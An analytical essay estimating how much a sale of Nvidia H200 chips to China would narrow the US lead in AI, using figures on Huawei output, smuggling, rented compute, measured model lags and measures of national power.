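Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI later put Huawei's output at 800,000. McGuire cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, while a SemiAnalysis figure that IFP converted into B300-equivalents equals about 730,000 Ascend 910Cs. The two figures may come from different SemiAnalysis reports.

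The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which has to sit beside the processor in most AI chips. McGuire reports SemiAnalysis's view that Huawei could have made up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, but lacked the memory to finish most of them. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave Huawei all its advanced capacity. Huawei also had stockpiles, including some 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made before the US government tightened its rules. Estimates of Huawei's output therefore depend on how much foreign memory the analyst thinks it had left.

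Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half would use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity, and more than a quarter would use smuggled memory or memory from older stockpiles. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

This dispute over Huawei's output matters much more for estimating what a sale adds than for comparing Huawei with Nvidia. On paper, the 89,000 H200s equal about 117,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would add 59% to an annual output of 200,000 chips but only 15% to an output of 800,000. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, it would have produced only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia.

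An H200 might also take the place of a Huawei chip instead of adding to China's total computing power. IFP thinks this is unlikely, because Chinese companies want far more chips than Huawei can make. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026. This is compatible with IFP's view, because Chinese suppliers could make most of the chips sold in China and still not meet demand.

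Smuggling is harder to count. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate the total smuggled by the end of 2025. One started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that criminal indictments and news investigations alleged had been diverted, then allowed for undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold. Combining the two gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI considered values from 10% to 80%.

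Customs records give some independent support for Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The *No Red Flags* estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips also falls within that range. If an eight-chip H200 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s.

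A smuggled chip may be less useful than a legal one. Nvidia won't service it, and a company that buys from several small dealers may struggle to assemble a large cluster. Legal buyers could concentrate their chips in large clusters. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s, split between four Chinese companies, would let each build a data centre three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025.

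Rented capacity is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. All four major American cloud providers declined to tell ChinaTalk how much compute they supplied to Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimated that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent. The November 2026 rule on remote access could shrink this source. If it does, each chip that Washington still allows Nvidia to sell will increase China's compute by a larger percentage.

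How long chips last affects both the computing power a sale adds and the size of the stock it adds to. IFP found that AI companies have typically used each generation of chips to train leading models for about four years. They keep older chips running for other work, and Google says that even its eight-year-old AI chips are fully in use. ChinaTalk did not subtract chips that had burned out, so its total may be too high. If the 89,000 H200s last four years, they provide 356,000 chip-years of computing. If they fail or become useless after two, they provide half that.

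### Whether exports take chips from American buyers

The January rule forbids exports that would delay American orders. In March 2026, IFP examined whether exports would cause such delays and reached different conclusions for chips Nvidia already had and chips it had yet to make.

IFP found little evidence that selling existing H200s to China would deprive American buyers of chips. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and its sales of Hopper chips outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Some Americans might still have bought H200s at the Chinese price, since online sellers were asking $30,000 to $34,000. Cloud companies had also raised the rental price to about $4.00 an hour, from $3.20 a year earlier.

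Making new chips for China could reduce American supply. Manufacturers had more orders than they could fill for advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them, and American companies wanted nearly all of their output. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a Blackwell B200 uses eight of the same type. If memory is the limit, making 100,000 H200s means making 75,000 fewer B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

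Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, disagrees in *Export Controls*, an article for the Washington think tank CSIS. He argues that H200 exports don't reduce production of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory, and that Nvidia therefore has no practical way to shift production from one to the other.

Howell compares the H200 only with Vera Rubin, but IFP's figure of 75,000 is for Blackwell, which uses the same memory as the H200. Even Vera Rubin's production isn't fully separate from the H200's. TSMC says its advanced production lines share 85–90% of their tools, and two of the three main memory makers use the same lines for both generations of memory. In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin, which is hard to reconcile with Howell's claim. He may be right about orders over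 a few weeks, but IFP has the better case over a year.

Nvidia had made another 250,000 H200s by early March, and these probably did use capacity that American customers wanted. The 89,000-chip order could have come from either batch. If Nvidia made all 89,000 in place of B200s, the United States lost about 151,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of its forecast additions for 2026. Diversion becomes important when sales are very large. In the B30A study, if China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output, fixed supply lowers the ratio from 2.4 to 1.7.

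### One order, several counterfactuals

The next table applies different counterfactuals to the same 89,000 chips. It counts one year's additions, assumes that the United States adds 19.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and ignores diversion. The ratios are illustrative and based on the published estimates above.

| What China would have added without the sale | H100-equivalents | Ratio without the sale | Ratio with the sale | Fall |
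|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 230,000 | 85 | 61 | 28% |
| All the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make | 880,000 | 22.3 | 20.2 | 9% |
| The same, plus smuggling at its 2025 level | 1.36 million | 14.4 | 13.5 | 6% |
| The same, but half the order replaces smuggled chips | 1.36 million | 14.4 | 14.0 | 3% |

If the whole order replaced smuggled chips, the ratio would not change. China's installed stock at the end of 2026 would be about 4.2 million H100-equivalents, including rented capacity, and measured against that stock, the order lowers the ratio by about 2%.

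The choice of counterfactual matters more for a larger order. If China had imported 900,000 H200s, close to the cap, the ratio in the second row would have fallen from 22 to 11. But if all 900,000 had replaced chips that Chinese companies would have smuggled or rented anyway, the ratio would have stayed at 22. Full replacement seems unlikely because it would require nearly twice as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025, or a large increase in rental while Washington is restricting it.

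## How many months of AI progress the added computing power buys

A Chinese company that buys H200s can use them to train models at larger scale or for longer, do experiments to find better training methods, or run more copies of a finished model.

A lead in months compares the quality of each country's best models. A larger training run affects the lead as soon as the new model comes out, and experiments affect it later, once researchers use the results. Running more copies of a model hardly affects it. If China and the United States had the same model, the measured lead would be zero even if American companies could run ten copies for every Chinese one. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the number of copies would matter in an all-out race or a war, because a country with a million new Blackwell chips could run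 more and faster copies than one with older Hopper chips. A figure in months therefore understates what a sale adds if the buyers use the chips mainly to run models.

### The conversion formula

Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows by a factor of g every year, and a sale multiplies a rival's compute by k. The sale moves the rival along a path that the leaders have already travelled. It saves at most the time the leaders took to multiply their own compute by k:

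months closed ≤ 12 × ln k ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the leaders' compute quadruples every year (g = 4), it doubles every six months, so doubling the rival's compute closes at most 6 months of the gap. At g = 10, the same doubling closes at most about 3.6 months.

The result is an upper limit because developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. If better methods account for half of all progress, the leaders make the same progress in half the time it would take through added compute alone, so doubling the rival's compute narrows the gap by half as many months.

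*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how fast methods improve in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public set of training data from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better designs the same effect as 3.7 times more. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to about 44 times more compute over six years, or 1.9 times more each year. GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest experiment, and the experiments left out anything that companies keep secret.

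The growth rate, g, depends on which models an analyst compares. According to Epoch AI's data, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 calculations. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 24 times as many, which implies growth by a factor of 3.9 a year. GPT-5, released a month later, took about three times as many as GPT-4, which implies a factor of 1.6 a year. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. An analyst could instead use the growth of the world's installed stock of AI compute, which tripled in 2025.

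| Basis for g | g | Months closed by a doubling, compute alone | The same, if methods also improve 1.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| World's installed stock in 2025 | 3 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 1.6 | 17 | 7.5 |

The 17-month figure in the last row is misleading. GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4 mostly for reasons other than the size of its training run, so a doubling of compute can't have been worth nearly a year and a half of progress. Once the calculation accounts for better methods, the three estimates are much closer together. They also roughly match a rule of thumb from the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a doubling is worth 3.6 to 7.2 months.

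### Whose compute the sale multiplies

The other input, k, can vary even more. The 89,000 H200s that Nvidia's October quarter might represent would add about 2% to all the compute available to China at the end of 2026. At g = 4, that would close at most five days of the gap. An order of 900,000, close to the cap in the January rule, would add about 21% and close 1.7 months. The same 900,000 chips would close 6 months if k counted only the compute China adds in one year, because they would double that amount. The total stock is probably the better base, because companies use chips to train leading models for about four years.

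National totals also don't show how many companies share the chips. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the United States had five times China's compute in 2024, but forecast that China would lag by only 3 to 6 months through 2028. American compute is split among competing companies, while the group expected Beijing to pool most of China's in one national project. That project would have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the largest American project. The conversion formula gives a similar lag, with these ratios of 1.5 and 2 corresponding to 3.5 and 6 months at g = 4.

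Even a modest order could matter if the chips went to a single laboratory. Suppose a Chinese laboratory already had the equivalent of 200,000 H100s and received all 89,000 H200s. Its computing power would rise by 45%, which would advance its AI progress by up to 3.2 months. If it received 10,000, about what several big Chinese internet companies had obtained by November 2026, the gain would be less than two weeks.

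### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts usually measure the current lead as the time since the best American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score, and the result depends on which tests they use.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong AI models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best fits each AI model's results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. American companies made every leading model in that period.

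CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own benchmarks on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to the top American models on some popular rankings. scaling01 estimated how far behind it was by placing it between the American models that scored just below and just above it on two indexes. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale, using a preliminary score, and 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The second index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

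*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compares models that anyone can download with proprietary ones, using a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became downloadable on 4 November, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The comparison roughly measures the national gap only because the best open model is Chinese and the best proprietary one is American. It leaves out any stronger model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

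| Source | Date of comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka | November to December 2026 | 2.1–3.1 months |

Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, has put the lead at 18 months, more than twice CAISI's figure.

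Some of the lower estimates probably understate how far behind Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public test questions they have seen. American companies also hold back some of their best models. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, so measuring from internal use instead of release would increase the estimated American lead.

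Estimates of the lag also depend on the statistical test. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four months, but it counted an open model as having caught up if it could plausibly be as good. Requiring a higher score raised the estimate to six months. The average difference in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

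A percentage gap is harder still to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and described this as near parity. That gap could take weeks or a year to close, depending on how fast scores on the test are rising. It can also hide large differences between fields. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a study of hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2%. The gap in this field looks less dramatic when measured in months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the best open model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about half a year behind.

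Forecasts, unlike measured leads, estimate how long China will need to reach today's American level. Extending the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That lag is about twice the one measured for Kimi K3. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months by 2028 is also a forecast, so it should not be averaged with measured leads. Forecasts are arguably more relevant to valuing a sale, since chips delivered today will train models that come out next year.

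### What weakens the link between chips and months

If compute explained the whole American lead, Epoch AI's ratio of about 7:1 in installed compute would put China 17 months behind at g = 4, which is close to Allen's estimate. CAISI and Raschka measured the lead at eight and three months, about a half and a fifth of those 17 months. If each doubling is worth proportionally less, doubling China's compute closes 1 to 3 months of the gap instead of 6, and the 900,000 H200s close 0.3 to 0.8 months instead of 1.7. This adjustment is crude, because compute isn't the only difference between the two countries, but it is the only one here based on the observed lead. An analyst who counts only one year's additions of compute and skips the adjustment gets 6 months for the same H200s, about twenty times the lowest figure of 0.3.

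Copying may explain part of the difference. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade its work. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much they gained. scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and suggested distillation as a possible cause. scaling01 also listed innocent explanations, including that it's easier to follow a leader than to go first, and had little confidence in using this method to date the copying.

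If Chinese laboratories can copy an American model within a few months of its release, extra training compute closes less of the gap. They would still need chips to train on the American model's answers and to run the resulting model. A country that stole a finished model would not need to train it, but would still need chips to run each copy.

Better methods also weaken the link between computing power and AI progress. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used about a fifth of the training compute of the original GPT-4 but scored 19 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4. In under three years, better methods produced a gain that no plausible chip sale could have produced alone. But American companies had access to many of the same methods. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, because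 advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen. If so, better methods make a given compute advantage worth fewer months of progress, but compute still determines which country is ahead.

Compute also helps researchers find those methods, since they have to test their ideas on chips. The AI Futures Project notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. Its forecasters used this to argue that Chinese talent can't make up for a shortage of chips. In their model, having a thousand times as many top researchers makes progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers have to wait for compute. They concluded that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make very little difference.

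The forecasters' own numbers don't support that conclusion. If returns diminished at the same rate throughout, four times the talent would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. If the queue for chips lengthens as researchers are added, the early returns would be even higher. The forecasters make a better argument when they doubt that China has such an advantage at all, since American companies recruit worldwide.

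Chips add no computing power if the buyer lacks the electricity to run them. This is less of a worry for a buyer in China than it might be elsewhere. The AI Futures Project expects China's large advantage in energy to matter little before the 2030s because China has too few chips to use the power, a shortage that a sale would relieve.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Added computing power would speed up AI progress more if chips could do the work of researchers. METR, a research group that tests AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

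nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gave another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Progress at OpenAI had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, so the company may simply have made the same gain later. Epoch AI's data fit the account of 2024, with the best score on its index rising almost twice as fast after April of that year.

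In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's published graph and suggested that a one-time jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted the data well. METR saw internal evidence that neither critic had, which is a reason to give its judgement more weight. But Anthropic let it publish very little of that evidence, and the public scores aren't enough to determine the cause.

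A second METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), used the pretraining loss of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

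That comparison starts from an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made its models much better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Such a delayed release seems likely to explain much of the jump, in which case the new pace won't last. Loss also misses part of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

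When progress accelerates, whatever the cause, a given difference in loss amounts to fewer months. Before February 2026, a model whose loss was 0.022 higher than OpenAI's best was a year behind. At the newer pace, the same difference amounts to about seven weeks. A Chinese laboratory could therefore appear to catch up by ten months without improving its model at all. Faster progress at the frontier also reduces the number of months by which a given chip sale narrows the gap, even though each of those months contains more progress.

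The conversion formula treats extra compute as a single step forward. But if AI systems can do research, a laboratory that runs them on its new chips can move faster for as long as the chips last. Chinese laboratories would start with weaker AI researchers than American ones, though perhaps not at every task. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matches Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that gets more speed out of each chip, which would reduce the chip time each experiment needs.

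Suppose 900,000 H200s made Chinese research 10% faster. China would then make 1.2 months more progress each year than it would have without them. If the chips lasted four years, the total gain would be nearly 5 months, compared with 1.7 months from the formula. If AI doubled the speed of American research over the same period and left Chinese research otherwise unchanged, China would still fall much further behind, and the sale would offset only about a tenth of the ground it lost.

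## How much power a lead confers

Suppose a chip sale cuts the American lead from eight months to six and a half. The sale hurts the United States only if it could have used its better models in those six weeks to gain something, such as a rival's secrets or a larger share of the world's business. To estimate the size of the loss, an analyst needs a measure of power, and political scientists haven't agreed on one even for countries without AI.

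### Measuring a country's power

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which the political scientist J. David Singer devised in 1963. It covers total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* calculates a country's score by averaging its shares of the world total for all six. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. By this index China was 40% more powerful, though the United States spent several times as much on its armed forces. Steel alone now adds more than 0.08 to China's score, because China makes more than half the world's steel.

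Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks such totals mislead because they ignore what a country must spend on feeding, policing and defending its own people. In *The Power of Nations*, he proposes measuring what is left over. He points out that China lost the Opium Wars even though its economy and defence budget were more than twice the size of Britain's and its army of 800,000 faced a British force of 7,000. His rough measure of net resources is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. GDP per person stands in for efficiency, including how well a country's armed forces use what they have, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Beckley's later book.

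Beckley's index equals GDP squared, divided by population. The International Monetary Fund projects a 2026 GDP of $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China, as reprinted in Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*. The American economy is 1.54 times as large, and squaring that gives 2.4. China has about 4.1 times as many people, so the American score is nearly ten times the Chinese one.

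That result depends on market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in China, China's economy is $11.7 trillion larger than America's, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). America's score on Beckley's index then falls to about 2.2 times China's. As an illustration, the last column shows the contest function's result for each ratio with a decisiveness of 1.

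| Measure | US score ÷ China's score | Chance that the United States prevails |
|---|---|---|
| CINC, 2007 | 0.7 | 42% |
| GDP × GDP per person, 2026, purchasing power parity | 2.2 | 69% |
| GDP × GDP per person, 2026, market exchange rates | 9.8 | 91% |

The scores are from different years, but a newer CINC score would probably put China further ahead, since its shares of the world's steel and energy have grown since 2007. The choice of index also changes the estimated harm from a sale. A 1% rise in China's power lowers America's chances about three times as much in the top row as in the bottom one, because the outcome is less certain there.

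Researchers who use other indices disagree by decades about when China overtakes the United States. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) found that it does so before 2060 in 26 of 29 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. On CINC, China was already ahead by 2007. On Beckley's index, oddly, a country that lost a poor region with 20% of its people and 5% of its output would score 13% higher.

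None of these indices includes AI. If China imported 900,000 H200s, close to the January cap, they would affect its CINC score only through the electricity they use. That would be about 10 terawatt-hours a year, which would raise the score by roughly 0.00001, or 0.005% of its 2007 value. In *AI Sovereignty*, by contrast, Clancy and Naugle (2026) model a country's national power in AI as depending on its total compute, supplemented by a count of its leading models. The same chips would add about 21% to the compute available to China, some four thousand times the percentage change in CINC. Clancy and Naugle call their measure notional, and it covers only power from AI. Nobody has a tested way to combine it with measures of military and industrial power.

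### The Pentagon's workshop on technology transfer

In December 2011 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-run military competition, hosted a workshop for specialists in export controls and foreign technology. They discussed whether the United States should give more advanced technology to friendly countries near China, at the risk that China would steal it. The workshop report, Long Term Strategy Group's *Technology Transfer Net Assessment* (2012), sets out three questions to ask about a proposed transfer. The government blacked out parts of the second and third before releasing the report.

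1. Would the recipient end up further ahead of its rivals, given that they might steal the technology?
2. How would the country on the other side react?
3. How would the recipient's forces use the technology, and what could opponents do to neutralise it?

Existing policy relied on a single yes-or-no test, whether the recipient could protect the technology as well as the United States did.

A recurring topic in the discussion was how well a country absorbs the technology it gets. Saddam Hussein's air force had modern fighters, but the regime didn't trust its pilots enough to let them train properly. After decades of effort, China still couldn't make jet engines that lasted even a tenth as long as American ones. Much of the knowledge it lacked was tacit, meaning that experts had it but never wrote it down. The atomic bomb was probably an exception, because the field was so new in the 1940s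 that it depended on a few secrets. Soviet spies saved their country a great deal of time by obtaining them.

In this respect, AI chips are more like the bomb than the jet engine. Chinese companies have used Nvidia's chips and software for years, so they could start using an H200 soon after it arrived. Their experience doesn't show what the Chinese armed forces could do with the resulting models, which is much harder to observe from Washington. The workshop's participants thought even ordinary information about how well foreign forces trained and maintained their equipment had become hard to get.

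A rival can also add to the value of a lead by wasting money on a poor defence. After the United States used cruise missiles against Iraq in 1991, the Chinese military first responded by buying more anti-aircraft guns, because its senior officers overrated them.

Some participants warned against demanding precise answers. Earlier attempts to express Soviet military power as one number had led analysts to treat an intercontinental missile as the equivalent of several million AK-47 rifles, even though only the missile could destroy Chicago in half an hour. An estimate in dollars runs the same risk when it adds faster office work in Shanghai to better Chinese codebreaking. But the group agreed that analysts could make rough but adequate forecasts of how a rival would shift its military spending, and had done so before.

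### A lead too short to use

Many people who think an AI lead confers little power begin by arguing that the lead disappears quickly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a lead will last the "durable lead assumption". Abiri is arguing against scrapping safety rules to win a race with China, but the assumption matters just as much for chip sales. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's computing infrastructure and nearly twelve times its private investment in AI.

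Abiri gives several reasons why a lead in AI may not last. The cost of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in two years, which let poorer competitors keep up. Developers made about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 publicly available. Researchers also take their know-how with them when they change employers, and in 2022 nearly half of the top researchers had studied in China as undergraduates.

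Later evidence weakens this argument. If the Chatbot Arena margin had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have vanished by May 2025. Nearly a year after that, the US government's testers still put China's DeepSeek about eight months behind. The MMLU result partly reflects an exam that had become too easy, since two models that both score around 90% can't be far apart on it. Chinese companies have followed closely for years, but if they always stay eight months behind, the US keeps its lead.

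Slow adoption doesn't remove it either. Borrowing the workshop's idea of absorption time, the lead in what armed forces can use is:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

If both countries' forces take three years to turn a new model into working equipment, the United States keeps its eight-month lead. But if China takes two years and the United States three, China has the equipment four months earlier despite starting behind. So the sceptic needs to show more than ordinary delay: either that China absorbs AI faster, or that being eight months ahead in the field hardly matters.

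Companies do absorb AI slowly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. That suggests a better model would give either country less power than the gains in coding activity imply, because only part of those gains reaches finished products.

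A second argument is that weapons don't need much compute. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) dispute that a model's danger grows with the computing power behind it. The Ukrainian military uses AI models about a thousandth the size of small language models, on Nvidia boards with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's power. A Chinese data set called Zhousidun gives developers what they need to train software to identify the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. A ban on H200s wouldn't stop anyone from building either system.

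These cases show that one important class of weapons does not require the chips in a licensed sale, but they provide little evidence about tasks that do require large models. Gupta and Reddie's proposed definition of a weaponised system includes software that can find unknown security flaws or design new pathogens, and the best American models were still well ahead of China's Kimi K3 at hacking in 2026.

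### A steady edge in cyber operations, intelligence and output

A more moderate view is that better AI helps a country a little in many contests at once, every year, without settling any of them. Clancy and Naugle compare AI models to generations of fighter aircraft. A fleet of mostly fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation ones, but the advantage shrinks as the generations get closer, and a lead of a few months is one generation at most.

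Computer security shows how such an edge could work. Suppose a new American model finds software flaws that no earlier model could, and companies fix half of the remaining ones every four months. If a comparable Chinese model arrives after eight months, 25% of the flaws are still open. If selling China 900,000 H200s brings that model forward by 1.7 months, the upper limit for a sale of that size, 34% are open. With the cruder adjustment for how weakly compute has predicted the actual lead, the figure is about 26%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why a month matters more to a country that repairs its software quickly. If repairs took years, most of the flaws would be open whether or not the chips were sold.

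In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing most of the work. A year later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks since September, as criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency judged the attacks to be faster and more persistent but not novel, and believed that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

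Both reports are evidence that AI helps attackers, but weaker evidence that a national lead in AI does. The Chinese group used an American model, for which it needed an account but not a data centre. Many of the later attackers used models that anyone can download. A lead matters most when a country keeps its best models private and its opponent's defences are good enough that only attacks using those models succeed.

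For economic output, the number of chips may matter more than the lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a collection of capable AI agents resembles a skilled workforce, so a country's power will depend on both how good its agents are and how many chips it has to run them. The number of chips also matters to an intelligence agency that intercepts more phone calls than its staff can listen to. On this view, the damage from a sale depends on the compute it adds rather than the months it takes off the lead, and would rise fairly evenly with the number of chips, with no point at which a sale suddenly becomes dangerous.

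Military planners have begun to treat compute as a target. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's use of drones against data centres, and say this risk was largely hypothetical when they began their work in January 2026. Such attacks fit the view that compute confers power, but armies attack many other things too, and an attack doesn't show how much power the target provided.

### A lead that feeds on itself

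The largest estimates come from people who expect AI to improve itself, so that a small head start becomes overwhelming. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could subdue its opponents in most disputes, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could overcome that nuclear deterrent too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down the missiles, and its opponents' survival would depend on its goodwill.

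Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has asked whether one country could reach a similar position without fighting anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Under ordinary, steady growth, a country that stays eight months behind another on the same path always has the same fraction of its output. Davidson worries that AI could make growth accelerate, because a larger economy can buy more chips and robots, which do more of the work and make the economy grow faster still. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers, with China following the same path as the United States eight months later. Each figure is American output divided by Chinese output.

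| Months from the start | Output doubles every 12 months | First doubling takes 12 months, and each later one half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 22 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 23 | 1.6 | 9 |

A sale that closed 1.7 months of the gap would lower the last figure from 9 to 7.3.

No real economy could grow as the right-hand column shows for long, because power stations take years to build and growth would eventually hit some limit. China would reach the same limit eight months after the United States, and the ratio would fall back towards 1. The advantage lasts only if the leader first uses it to do something irreversible, such as disarming its rival or claiming resources that the rival can't take back. Davidson's argument therefore depends on the leader's willingness to act as well as on the mathematics of growth.

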